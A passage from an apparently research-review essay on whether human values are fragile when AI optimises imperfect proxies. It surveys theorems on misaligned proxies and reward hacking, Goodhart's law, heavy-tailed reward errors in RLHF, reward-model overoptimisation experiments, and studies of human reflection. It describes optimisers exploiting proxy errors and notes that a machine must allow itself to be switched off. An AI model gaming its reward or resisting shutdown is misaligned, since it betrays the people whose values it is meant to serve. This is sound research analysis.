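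Yudkowsky's examples, such as the mind without boredom, each remove one component of value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this kind of error mathematically. In the model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is better. A robot optimises a proxy that covers only some of them. The attributes compete for shared resources, so they cannot all increase forever, and each has a floor, the lowest level it can reach.

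The first result is that if the robot's optimisation converges, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible value. Suppose a missing attribute were still above that value. The robot could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the proxy includes. This would raise the robot's score, so the optimisation can't have converged.

The floor might be harmless, so the paper's main theorem adds a condition. The condition concerns the set of states that satisfy the resource constraint and have at least a given level of utility, ignoring the floors. This set must be compact for every level, which roughly means that changing the world far enough in any direction either breaks the resource constraint or brings utility below that level. The theorem is that this condition holds exactly when optimizing every incomplete proxy eventually pushes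 utility below any given level, provided that the floor of a missing attribute is low enough.

The proof that the condition leads to harm uses the same swap. Among the feasible states worth at least the chosen level, one scores highest on the proxy. From there, the robot can raise its score further by giving up a little of an attribute missing from the proxy. Its final choice must therefore be worth less than the chosen level.

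In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth gives the example of someone who values happiness *x* and beauty *y* equally, so their utility is *x* + *y*. They can have any non-negative amounts that satisfy 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20. The best choice is about 3.32 of each, worth 6.64. A robot that maximises only happiness raises it to about 4.25 and leaves no beauty. If the world started with 3 of each, its value falls from 6 to about 4.25. If beauty could fall to −10, the same robot would reduce the total to about −5.7, and a lower floor would reduce it further.

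Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a recommender system that produces advertising revenue, good engagement, varied content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. If the system optimises a proxy that covers only revenue and engagement, utility rises at first and then falls. The system ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1 out of a possible 20. Full optimisation can't produce a worse result, because negative well-being would also use up part of the limit on squares. The example therefore shows the decline but not the unlimited loss, which occurs only if reducing an attribute always frees resources.

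### When an omission does harm

Neth argues that the compactness condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the actual floors may not be low enough. If the world in his example starts with 2 of each, worth 4, the robot that ignores beauty improves it to 4.25. The condition is too strong because it excludes every utility function with a limit to how bad things can get. For any level below that limit, every affordable state is worth at least that much. These states include ones with less and less of everything, without end, so the set isn't compact. The theorem therefore doesn't cover any value function on a 0-to-1 scale.

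Neth proposes two other conditions. Under Minimal Balance, every best feasible state has at least one missing attribute above its floor. Since the robot drives every missing attribute to its floor, it can't reach a best state. Under Actual Balance, some missing attribute is above its floor today, and any feasible state with that attribute at its floor would be worse than the present. The robot then eventually makes the world worse than it is today. These conditions also require less precise values. Actual Balance requires only a ranking of outcomes, and Minimal Balance requires only identifying the best ones.

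Omissions can also be harmless. In another of Neth's examples, *x* + *y* can be at most 5, true utility is *x* + 2*y*, and the proxy counts only *y*. The robot puts everything into *y*, which is what the person would have done.

Even when Minimal Balance holds, the loss may be tiny. Suppose true utility is *x* + 0.01√*y*, the total of *x* and *y* can be at most 1, and the robot ignores *y*. The best choice sets *y* to 0.000025, so the condition holds, but the robot loses only about 0.0025% of the achievable value. Actual Balance guarantees a real decline, but only by assuming most of the conclusion, namely that the state the robot is heading toward is worse than the present one. Neither condition determines how quickly things go wrong, and Neth acknowledges that his results concern the long run.

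Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study a person who keeps revising the proxy. If the robot may wreck one attribute for a negligible gain in another, the only safe strategy is to switch it off at once. The person can do better if they can measure how much utility an extra unit of resources would buy in each attribute. At each step, they tell the robot to trade off only the attributes where resources do the most and the least good, and to hold everything else constant. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this process converges on the best feasible state if utility is smooth and has diminishing returns.

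Neth objects that someone who could measure all of this would hardly need a proxy. He suggests stopping when things start to get worse instead. That requires less information, but the person still has to notice the decline, and the machine has to let itself be switched off.

### Counting everything at the wrong rates

Neth points out that a proxy that leaves out no attributes could still be wrong if it adds them up with the wrong weights. Cross and colleagues studied errors of this kind. Their "tradeoff proxy" is a value function that increases with everything people want more of, but may differ from people's values in how much of one attribute is worth giving up for another.

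Cross and colleagues assume that the feasible combinations of attributes are bounded. They prove that every point on the Pareto frontier, where you can't get more of one attribute without losing some of another, is the unique optimum of some tradeoff proxy. Optimizing the worst tradeoff proxy therefore gives people the worst outcome on the frontier, but no tradeoff proxy gives them a worse outcome than that.

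With two attributes, this is because every point on the frontier has a downward-sloping curve through it that touches the feasible region nowhere else. A machine that is indifferent between all the points on this curve and prefers anything above it will choose that frontier point, since all the other feasible points lie below the curve. Most of the proof consists of constructing such a surface for any number of attributes and any bounded region. In the paper's example, a restaurant's AI values both meals served and customer satisfaction, but some tradeoff proxy would make it sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

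Cross and colleagues also mention a person who values 2*a* + *b* and a machine that values *a* + 2*b*. How much the person loses from this error depends on what is feasible. Suppose *a*² + *b*² can be at most 1 and neither attribute can be negative, so the feasible set is a quarter disk. The person's best option is *a* = 2/√5 and *b* = 1/√5, worth √5, or about 2.24. The machine swaps the two amounts, and its choice is worth 4/√5 to the person, or about 1.79, which is 80% of the best.

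If instead *a* + *b* can be at most 1, the person would choose *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, which is worth 2 to them. The machine chooses *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, which is worth only 1 to the person. The table adds two more feasible sets, in which the amounts also can't be negative.

| Feasible set | Best true value | True value of the machine's choice | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* ≤ 1 and *b* ≤ 1 | 3 | 3 | 100% |
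| *a*² + *b*² ≤ 1 | 2.24 | 1.79 | 80% |
| *a* + *b* ≤ 1 | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| *a* + 1.9*b* ≤ 1 | 2 | 0.53 | 26% |

In the first row, the attributes don't compete, so the machine maximises both and the error does no harm. On the quarter circle, each extra unit of *b* requires giving up more *a* than the last, so the machine always keeps some *a*. On a straight budget line, the trade-off is constant, so the machine can give up *a* completely.

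The loss from this error can't be much larger than in the last row. When neither attribute is negative, the machine's value for any outcome is between half and twice the person's, so its choice is worth at least a quarter as much to the person as the best feasible outcome, whatever the feasible set. More generally, if no attribute is negative and every weight is wrong by at most a factor of *r*, the person gets at least 1/*r*² of the achievable value. If the weights are all within 1%, that is about 98%, so value is not fragile to small errors in the weights.

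The guarantee no longer holds when goods and bads can offset each other. Suppose a person values happiness minus suffering, and the machine gives happiness 1% too much weight and suffering 1% too little. It can choose between a world with 10 units of happiness and no suffering, and a world with 1,000 units of happiness and 1,005 of suffering. It rates the first at 10.1 and the second at about 15, so it picks the second, which the person values at −5.

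The theorem about the Pareto frontier doesn't limit how wrong the machine's exchange rates can be, so the worst proxy may be very different from the person's values. On the quarter circle, optimizing the worst tradeoff proxy puts everything into *b* and keeps only 45% of the best true value. With the simple budget, the worst proxy keeps 50%. The quarter circle loses less value than the simple budget under the error above, but slightly more in the worst case.

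Cross and colleagues find that a total catastrophe, meaning the lowest human value anywhere in the feasible region, requires the region to have an unusual shape. It must contain a point that is neither better nor worse in every respect than any other feasible point, allowing for ties. A tilted rhombus can have such a point. Every set in the table includes the option of having nothing, which is worse than anything on the frontier, so none of them has one.

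### A few badly misjudged outcomes

A machine might also agree with people about almost every outcome but misjudge a few. In the 1,000-outcome world from earlier sections, the machine overrated one worthless outcome and was right about all the others. Cross and colleagues prove that one such error is enough to cause a catastrophe in any finite world where people value some outcomes more than others but no outcome is perfect. The machine rates one of the worst outcomes as perfect, so it prefers that outcome to all others.

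If people rate some outcomes as perfect, with the top rating of 1, and use at least three different ratings overall, a catastrophic proxy needs at least one more error than there are perfect outcomes. If the proxy also gave even one of the perfect outcomes a 1, that outcome would be among its top-rated outcomes, and some optimiser would choose it. A proxy that is catastrophic under every optimiser therefore has to underrate all the perfect outcomes and overrate at least one of the worst. If the 250 best outcomes in the example were worth 1 instead of 0.9, a catastrophic proxy would need at least 251 errors.

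This protection depends partly on the strict definition of a catastrophe, which excludes ties between good and bad outcomes. With a single error, the worthless outcome would tie with the 250 perfect ones, and some optimisers would still choose it. The protection also depends on the cap on ratings. If the machine could rate an outcome at 1.1, one error would again be enough to cause a catastrophe.

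The result is worse for continuous worlds, where a state is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, such as the positions of atoms in a box. The human and machine value functions are continuous, and each reaches 0 and 1. The machine passes a test if the share of states where its rating differs from the human rating by more than a set tolerance is below a set limit. Cross and colleagues prove that for any human values, tolerance and limit, some catastrophic proxy passes.

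The proxy is the human value function with its highest and lowest values trimmed by less than the tolerance and two narrow spikes added. One spike rises to 1 at a state that humans rate at 0, and the other falls to 0 elsewhere so that the proxy still uses the full scale. Both spikes can be as thin as the test requires. The top of the upward spike is the proxy's only maximum, so unlimited optimisation takes the machine to one of the worst states.

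The proof assumes that the test samples states from a continuous distribution, so the probability of sampling any particular state is zero. If people had only one worst state and the test always checked it, total catastrophes would be impossible. But some proxies that passed the test could still lead to outcomes arbitrarily close to the worst.

### Whether a higher score can ever be worse

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) sets a much stricter standard. It calls a proxy unhackable if increasing the expected proxy reward can never reduce the expected true reward. The paper considers all policies, including those that choose actions at random, and proves that two reward functions that rank policies differently can be unhackable only if one of them is constant.

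Suppose a person values 1.01*a* + *b* and a machine has the nearly identical value function *a* + 1.01*b*. If the machine gives up one unit of *a* for one unit of *b*, its score rises by 0.01 and the person's falls by 0.01. A machine that can randomise can make tiny adjustments in any direction, so a swap that harms the person is nearly always available.

But even if we know that a proxy is hackable, we don't know how much a person would lose, or whether a strong optimiser would make the harmful swap. When *a* and *b* could each independently reach 1, the person who valued 2*a* + *b* lost nothing from a machine that fully optimised *a* + 2*b*. That proxy is still hackable, because the machine could make a bad swap before it reaches the best outcome.

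The result also changes if the machine has only a finite set of policies to choose from. Skalse and colleagues prove that useful unhackable pairs always exist for such sets. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls the original definition "particularly strict" and compares only two policies, the one that is best under a repaired reward and a reference policy. In that paper's setting, the repaired reward is unhackable relative to those two. This guarantee is much weaker, but it covers the switch that the optimiser would actually make.

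### Rare but enormous errors

Other theorems assume that errors vary at random between options, with no fixed limit on their size. The proxy score is the true value plus an error, so strong selection may pick options with huge errors instead of options with high true value.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome of over-optimising a proxy depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly large errors become rare. They call Goodhart's law weak when over-optimising is useless for the true goal, and strong when it is harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* extends the analysis to errors that aren't independent of the goal. It also describes a benign case where the correlation between proxy and goal goes to zero at high scores but the goal still approaches its maximum. So the vanishing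 correlation that Carlsmith's rough argument for fragility relies on isn't enough to show that the result will be bad.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that the harmful case is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because errors can grow in the many directions that the proxy leaves open. The paper also notes that the theorems cover only specific families of distributions, and that nobody can measure the tail of the errors without a mathematical description of the true goal. Its claim about general-purpose AI is therefore a judgement that the theorems don't establish.

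Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study errors in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model to earn a reward estimated from people's judgements. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, measured by KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors in the reward are light-tailed, loosening this penalty lets the best policies achieve arbitrarily high true utility. If the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original model.

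A calculation shows how the penalty can fail. Suppose the original model's outputs have an error above *t* with probability 1/*t*². A new policy moves 0.1% of its probability to outputs with errors above a million. This raises the expected reward by about 1,000 points, with a KL divergence of only about 0.03 bits. Moving a millionth of the probability to outputs with errors above a trillion adds a million points, with an even smaller divergence of about 0.00006 bits. Both policies behave almost exactly like the original model, so people gain practically nothing. If the errors followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, moving 0.1% of the probability to errors above 1,000 would add just one point, and the divergence would be about 720 bits.

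Kwa and colleagues measured some existing reward models and found errors consistent with light tails. They warn that future sources of reward may have heavy-tailed errors, because heavy-tailed distributions are common in the real world. A reward with a fixed maximum and minimum can't have a heavy tail, but the machine in the 1,000-outcome world still fails because its one error is just large enough to beat every correct rating.

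### How likely a bad proxy is

Proving that a catastrophic proxy exists doesn't establish how often training would produce one. Cross and colleagues say the spike in their proof isn't "particularly natural", and they expect the most natural proxies to be well aligned if the test is strong. Estimating the risk would require assigning a probability to each possible proxy.

The answer depends heavily on that choice. Suppose some of the 1,000 outcomes receive random ratings between 0 and 1, while the machine rates the rest correctly. With ten random ratings, an unlimited optimiser achieves an average true value of 0.64. With 50, the average is about 0.50, no better than picking an outcome at random, because the highest-rated outcome is almost always one with a random rating. But if all 1,000 ratings are wrong by at most 0.05, people lose nothing, because the machine always chooses one of the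 250 best outcomes and no other outcome can receive a higher rating.

Cross and colleagues consider a simplicity prior, which they think would be natural because there is evidence that machine learning favours simple functions. Under such a prior, a function becomes half as likely with each extra bit in the shortest program that computes it. The length of that program depends on the language it is written in. Formally, choosing a language means choosing a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program.

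Suppose that in one language a good proxy takes 1,000 bits, while a catastrophic one takes 1,020 because its program also has to describe the spike. The good proxy is then about a million times more likely. A second language could use the single digit 1 for the catastrophic proxy and put a 0 in front of every program from the first language. It can express everything the first one could, but it gives the catastrophic proxy half the total probability. Other languages could bring that probability as close to zero or one as you like. Cross and colleagues conclude that they would need a stronger assumption about which universal machine a real training process resembles.

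### Ruling out the worst errors

A limit on the largest disagreement about any outcome does exclude the worst cases. If two value functions never differ by more than 0.05, one can't spike to 1 where the other is 0, and optimising one loses at most 0.1 by the standard of the other, as an earlier section showed.

This is hard to guarantee, because one unchecked outcome is enough to break it. It would be easier if values couldn't change abruptly. Suppose outcomes are points on a line from 0 to 1, and neither value function can change by more than 0.1 over a distance of 0.01. If the machine's favourite outcome is worthless to people, the two ratings must differ by more than 0.1 on at least 4.5% of the line. A test requiring the ratings to agree to within 0.1 on 96% of outcomes would catch the error.

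But this depends on the world being simple. With 100 dimensions instead of one, the region where the ratings differ by that much could make up less than one part in 10^100 of the world, so random checks would almost never find it. Checking systematically wouldn't help either, since even ten positions along each dimension would require 10^100 checks. The guarantee would also require knowing something about how the machine forms its values, not just how it rates sampled outcomes.

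### Fixed values and reflection

None of these models includes reflection. They all start with two finished value functions, so they can help estimate how large a loss a given difference causes, but not whether reflection would reduce that difference. Reflection may correct some kinds of error more easily than others. Someone who has thought only about happiness might realise that they care about beauty too, which would fix an omission. But two people could recognise everything that matters and still disagree about how to weigh it. In that case, the results about exchange rates would be more relevant than those about omissions.

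The person in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's interactive model changes the robot's goals over time, but her own utility function stays the same. A model of reflection would need value functions that change as people think, and a rule for how the differences between those functions grow or shrink.

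## Experiments on over-optimised objectives

Developers rarely write down a machine's values in full. They train it on examples of what people prefer, so its errors may be very different from a missing component or a single misrated outcome. Katja Grace made this point in the essay Turner reviewed. She compares leaving boredom or consciousness out of a written description of human values to describing a face and forgetting to mention nostrils. A machine-learning system trained on many faces makes mistakes too, but she expects its idea of a face to be very face-like most of the time. She guesses that learned values would also be much less likely than written ones to destroy all the value of the universe.

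One commenter suggested a test using image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures. The test is to find the image that a classifier rates as most cat-like and check whether it looks like a cat to people. If it does, then by analogy a learned model's perfect utopia might also be pretty good. The commenter then quoted an explanation of how researchers visualise neural networks, according to which optimising an image to activate a network as much as possible produces noise and meaningless fine patterns.

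This counts against Grace's analogy, but the result depends on which options the search can choose from. Here it could change every pixel independently. If it had to pick from a million photographs, it would probably pick one of a cat. A superintelligence that could rearrange matter at will would be more like the search that controls every pixel.

### What a good prediction would show

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, was more optimistic about learning. He pointed out that simple rules for recognising speech or images would also be fragile, yet machine learning handles both tasks well. He blamed the strange mistakes of image classifiers on limited data. He expected a system to learn roughly the human concept of a tree if it also had touch and sound, and could act on the world and see what happened.

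Wentworth agreed about trees but not about values. He argued that a system can predict hidden pixels very well without grouping things the way people do. Trees form natural clusters that help with prediction, whereas you can predict the world without attributing values to anything. People also mostly agree on what a tree is but disagree about values, and even about what values are.

Shah and Wentworth eventually realised that they were answering different questions. Shah was predicting what would happen, while Wentworth wanted a way to verify that a system had learned the right concepts. Wentworth compared the problem to building the world's largest bridge. The engineer might be reassured that earlier bridges of the same design had stood, but would still run simulations before building it. A record of good predictions would therefore support Shah's forecast but would not give Wentworth the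 guarantee he wanted.

Shah conceded that freezing a learned model of human values and then making the agent more capable was reasonably likely to go badly, but he expected a real agent to keep learning. Researchers can test the frozen case today if they replace human values with a standard they can compute.

### Using a model as the judge

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) did this with language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) in place of people. They used this "gold" model to compare pairs of responses to written instructions, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices. Each smaller model served as a proxy, and the gold model scored the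 results.

They optimised for the proxies in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, they had a language model write *n* responses and kept the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, they trained the language model itself to write responses with higher proxy scores.

With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell as the optimisation continued. Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence between the original language model and the optimised one. These formulas fitted the gold score well, with different values of *α* and *β* for each method:

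- best-of-*n*: *d*(*α* − *βd*)
- reinforcement learning: *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*)

The best-of-*n* formula gives the original model a score of zero. The score peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. Beyond that point, the optimised responses are worse than the original ones. For example, if *α* were 1 and *β* were 0.2, the score would peak when *n* was about 1,400 but wouldn't return to zero until *n* was about 200 billion. An experimenter could easily see the decline begin without coming close to a catastrophe.

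Gao and colleagues chose the formula for best-of-*n* after seeing results for up to 1,000 responses, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Neither formula has a lower limit, so both imply unlimited loss under unlimited optimisation, but this extrapolates far beyond the data.

### What moves the peak

With larger proxies, gold scores peaked higher and declined more slowly. Proxies of every size were barely better than guessing when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Beyond that, more data raised the gold scores and reduced over-optimisation.

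Gao and colleagues tried language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and the decline began at almost the same KL divergence in both. The larger model gained less from optimisation because it started out better. Two sizes aren't enough to establish a trend, and Gao and colleagues warn that their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately. They think their formulas may not hold for models that can.

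Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-*n*, both to improve the responses and to over-optimise them. The two methods looked more alike at equal proxy scores, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score. Penalising KL divergence had the same effect as stopping early, and didn't improve the gold score at any given divergence. The researchers caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

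Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart, because ordinary noise can't explain it. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise that varied as much as the gold score, each extra point of proxy score would bring half a point of gold score on average, however far the optimisation went. In an example of extremal Goodhart, a proxy trained on data where longer answers were always better might go on rewarding length after it had stopped helping.

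They also used their formula to estimate the effect of repeatedly collecting fresh labels and retraining the proxy, a process closer to the agent Shah had in mind. If *α* and *β* stay the same in every round and the distances add up, splitting the optimisation into four rounds moves the peak four times as far away and makes it four times as high. The researchers didn't test these assumptions, and they expect the result to fail once the rounds become too short.

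*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports a similar decline in a third method, direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on people's choices without a separate reward model.

### How much more data helps

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, looked for such a formula using newer and larger models. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies have 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then picked the best of up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. They also tried reweighting the responses exponentially by proxy score, as the Boltzmann optimiser does.

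The highest gold score that each proxy could reach grew roughly in line with √log *M*, where *M* is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √log *M* explained 99.2% of the variation between training runs and log *M* explained 99.0%, so the data hardly distinguish between them. A straight line explained only 57.1%. With noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the gold model's preferences, log *M* fitted the smallest proxy slightly better. The larger proxies fitted √log *M* better.

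Both formulas imply steeply diminishing returns. To repeat the improvement gained by going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a developer would need about 150 million comparisons if log *M* is right, and about 1.2 billion if √log *M* is right. Every dataset had 300 comparisons per prompt, so the smallest covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. The improvement may therefore come partly from the greater variety of prompts.

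Aouad and colleagues also derive a limit on what optimisation can achieve with limited data. In their model, the true scores of all possible responses are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of *σ*. A fraction *p* of them is relevant to any given prompt. If the KL divergence is at most *K*, measured with natural logarithms, the average improvement in true score is at most

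*σ*√(2 min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)}).

If *p* is 1% and there are 300,000 comparisons, the limit stops rising once *K* reaches about 8.7. Ten times as much data would raise that point by only about 2.3. The limit stops rising because the data contain no information about responses that never appeared in a comparison, so the expected value of those responses is the average. Carlsmith's rough argument for fragility makes a similar assumption about outcomes beyond the range where two value functions correlate.

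The model is more pessimistic than reality in one respect, because real reward models can learn something about one response from comparisons between others. The experiments also measure the peak's height, so the formula for *M* doesn't predict how far the gold score would fall after the peak.

### Scoring every model by every other

These experiments use a single standard to evaluate many imperfect copies of it. Carlsmith's claim is about any two agents whose values differ slightly, so a more direct test would use many value models and score each model's choices with the others.

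Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, collected data that allow a very small version of this. They had ten reward models score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word or a fragment of text, and each model had at least 128,000 of them. Of two models from the same developer, the one based on Google's Gemma scored "LOVE" highest, while the one based on Meta's Llama scored "freedom" highest.

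The Llama-based model gave "freedom" 3.36 and "LOVE" 3.25. Its average score was about −6.8, so using the Gemma-based model to choose the answer would lower the Llama-based model's score by only about 1% of the gap between its average and highest scores. On this evidence, neither value model is fragile, at least in this direction. A full test would also need the Gemma-based model's score for "freedom".

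In a larger test, a tester could train 20 value models in four groups of five. Models in one group differ only in their random seeds, which set details such as the order of the training data. In another group, the tester also changes 5% of the labels in a different way for each model. The remaining groups use labels from different people and different base models.

The choice of base model affects what a reward model favours. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that Llama-based reward models tend to favour words about individual achievement, while Gemma-based ones favour words about relationships. The difference persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models on identical data.

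Next, the tester measures how similar the models in each pair are, using the correlation *ρ* between their scores for ordinary responses that neither has seen. For comparison, it would help to know how much a single model's scores change when the tester rewords the question.

The tester then optimises for each model at several levels of power, from the best of 10 responses to the best of 60,000, and has all the models score the results. For an optimising model A and a judging model B, the loss is

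(B's score for its own choice − B's score for A's choice) / (B's score for its own choice − B's score for an unoptimised response).

These scores are averages over many prompts, and A and B choose from the same responses. Suppose an unoptimised response scores 0, B's own choice scores 3, and A's choice scores 2.4. The loss is then 20%. A loss of 100% means A's optimisation did not benefit B, and a higher loss means it harmed B. With 20 models, there are 380 pairs of optimiser and judge, and the tester can plot the loss for each pair against distance and power.

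With the simplest kind of error, the two models' scores jointly follow a normal distribution, and the loss is 1 − *ρ* at every level of power. Two models with a correlation *ρ* of 0.95 would lose 5% by each other's standards, whether they chose from 10 responses or 60,000. Fragility would appear as losses that rise well above this baseline as power increases.

| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
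| Losses stay close to 1 − *ρ* for nearly all pairs | Evidence against fragility at the levels of power tested |
| Losses exceed half for most pairs at high power, even when the models differ only in their seeds | Evidence for fragility |
| Losses exceed half, but closer pairs need much more power to get there | Fragility depends on power, and more accurate values make more optimisation safe |
| Losses stay small for most pairs but exceed 100% for a few | Evidence only for a claim about the worst case |

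The tester could also follow Gao and colleagues by fitting curves to the results for up to 1,000 responses and using the curves to predict the results for more than 1,000. If the predictions were accurate, it would be more reasonable to extrapolate a little further.

### Limits of these experiments

The judge in all of these experiments is a flawed model. Gao and colleagues asked, for example, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The response that the proxy scored highest out of ten was "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. The top response out of 100 described a tornado, and the gold model scored it at −0.34. The top response out of 30,000 described a pothole as a structural weakness that lets water in, and the gold model scored it at 0.55. The gold score had recovered to above that of "A sponge", although most people would still prefer the sponge answer.

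A related weakness of the cross-scoring test is that models trained on similar data may share errors, and would then give high scores to each other's nonsense. For example, both of the models that differed on love and freedom put words for minority groups among their lowest-rated answers. Low losses would show that the models' values are robust to the differences between them, but not that people would be happy with the results. Having people also judge a sample of the responses would help detect shared errors.

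The search also covers few of the possible responses, because best-of-*n* chooses only from what a language model would write anyway. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows more than 10^500 different responses of 100 tokens, and a search through 60,000 samples finds almost none of the strange ones. The tester could add a method that edits the text directly to raise its score, which would be closer to changing every pixel of an image than to picking one from a collection of photographs. But the models would still be scoring text, and a model that gives a high score to a description of a happy world might not give a high score to the world itself.

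None of these experiments involves values on reflection. The gold model's scores are fixed, and the differences between the value models come from training. To test Carlsmith's claim, a tester would have to apply an idealisation procedure to each value model before measuring the distances and losses.

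## Experiments on people who reconsider their values

To find out how much disagreement remains after reflection, a tester needs people who state their values, think them over and state them again. Researchers in economics, philosophy and political science have run experiments that do part of this, each testing one or two ingredients of reflection, such as consistency, time to think or discussion. None of the participants had anything close to full information, and most reflected for between a minute and a couple of hours.

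### Pointing out contradictions

In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) asked 596 Cornell students to imagine investing for retirement. Each student made 37 choices between safer and riskier plans, and many of these were the same choice presented differently. For example, one screen might show a 50% chance followed by another 50% chance, and a later one might show the same prospect as a single 25% chance. The two answers should match under expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk.

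The researchers then showed students their mismatched answers side by side and asked whether it made sense to choose differently. The students could change one answer, swap both or leave them alone. Students who had preferred some plans in a circle, as Francene does with her holidays, could rank those plans instead. Two to four weeks later, 237 of the students came back and repeated the whole process. Between the start of their first session and the end of their second, mismatches fell from 22.4% of the possible cases to 8.4%, and circular preferences fell from 38.1% to 5.3%.

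One kind of mismatch didn't decline. Some students chose a later investment differently depending on whether they had made the earlier decision that led to it. This happened in 13.9% of possible cases at the start and 14.2% at the end, so it may reflect what those students really want.

When students revised a mismatch, they said in 45.7% of cases that they had made a mistake the first time, and in another 38.4% that answering the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues treat both answers as signs that the students had come to understand their preferences better. But the second answer may not show this, since a reader of Carlsmith's egoist novel could say the same about the novel.

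A student can remove a mismatch by changing either answer, and might choose differently each time, so students can become consistent without settling on the same answers. Benjamin and colleagues therefore compared the two sessions. Students' initial answers matched across sessions in 68.1% of choices, and their final answers matched in 72.2%. For students who saw the same sums of money both times, the figures were 72.5% and 77.7%. Even after reflecting twice, these students gave different final answers on more than a fifth of the choices. These figures compare each student only with their own earlier answers, so they don't measure whether students became more like each other.

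### Principles against choices

In reflective equilibrium, people can give up either a principle or a judgement that conflicts with it. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, gave 110 people, mostly Ohio State undergraduates, a similar option with rules for choosing between lotteries. The participants first decided whether to accept each rule. One rule was that if you pick A from A, B and C, you should also pick A from just A and B. If a participant accepted a rule, the experimenters might later use it to make a choice that determined the participant's pay.

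About 85% of participants accepted each of the six standard rules. They also saw the opposite of each rule, such as picking B when C is no longer available, and only about 10% accepted those. Accepting a rule didn't help participants follow it. They broke the rules they had accepted 30% of the time and the ones they had rejected 24% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The researchers then showed participants each conflict between their choices and a rule they had accepted. When participants resolved a conflict, they usually kept the rule if it was a standard one and gave it up if it was an opposite one. In the 468 conflicts involving standard rules, participants changed their choices to fit the rule in 47%, gave up the rule in 13% and left the conflict unresolved in 37%. With the opposite rules, they changed their choices in 20% of conflicts and gave up the rule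 in 35%.

This result is weaker than it looks. In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the data one rule at a time and found a reliable difference between the standard rule and its opposite for only two of the six: the rule about A, B and C, and transitivity, which Francene breaks. They then tested the rule about A, B and C again on 451 people online. On average, people who had accepted and broken the rule corrected 21% of their violations, compared with 7% for its opposite. In the original laboratory experiment, the figures were about 71% and 17%. The difference between the rule and its opposite shrank from about 1.3 standard deviations to 0.5.

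The online participants may have paid less attention, since 51% of them accepted the opposite rule, compared with 12% in the laboratory. Nielsen and Rehbeck had also run an online experiment with 500 people, on a rule called independence. This rule implies that if you prefer one lottery to another, you should still prefer it after somebody mixes the same third lottery into both. Participants changed their choices to fit independence in 31% of conflicts, and to fit its opposite in 31% as well.

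People may violate independence because they reject it or because they don't understand it. Bayle and colleagues note that people kept violating it even after reading arguments in its favour, both in a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky and in recent studies. But the laboratory participants also left unresolved 49% of their conflicts with another rule, which 90% of them had accepted. That rule only requires choosing a lottery that gives a better chance of exceeding any given prize. It's hard to see why anyone would reject this on reflection, so confusion is a likely explanation. A tester who counts every remaining disagreement as a difference in values will therefore include disagreements caused by confusion.

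Changing choices to fit a principle doesn't always show careful thought either. In the online experiment, people who scored below average on a test of reflective thinking changed their choices to fit the independence rule 36% of the time and gave up the rule 17% of the time. People who scored above average were about equally likely to do either. Some participants may also have stopped resolving conflicts because they were tired. In a version of the laboratory experiment where people had to pay a dollar to choose for themselves, they left 33% of conflicts unresolved at their first opportunity and 65% at their last.

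### More time, reasons and discussion

Philosophers sometimes dismiss surveys of ordinary people's judgements on the grounds that the participants haven't thought hard enough. *On Second Thought* (Kneer, Colaço and colleagues, 2022) reports five experiments, with more than 1,800 participants in total, that tested this objection. In one scenario, Wanda reads the time from a station clock that has been broken for days but happens to be right. Most philosophers agree that she doesn't know the time, while other people are divided.

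To encourage some participants to think harder, the experimenters made them wait 40 to 60 seconds before answering, promised double pay for the right answer, warned them that they would have to explain their answers, or gave them a maths puzzle first. Overall, these methods made no clear difference to people's answers. The main exception was a follow-up with 264 people, in which those promised double pay were more likely to say that Wanda knew the time, and so agreed less with philosophers.

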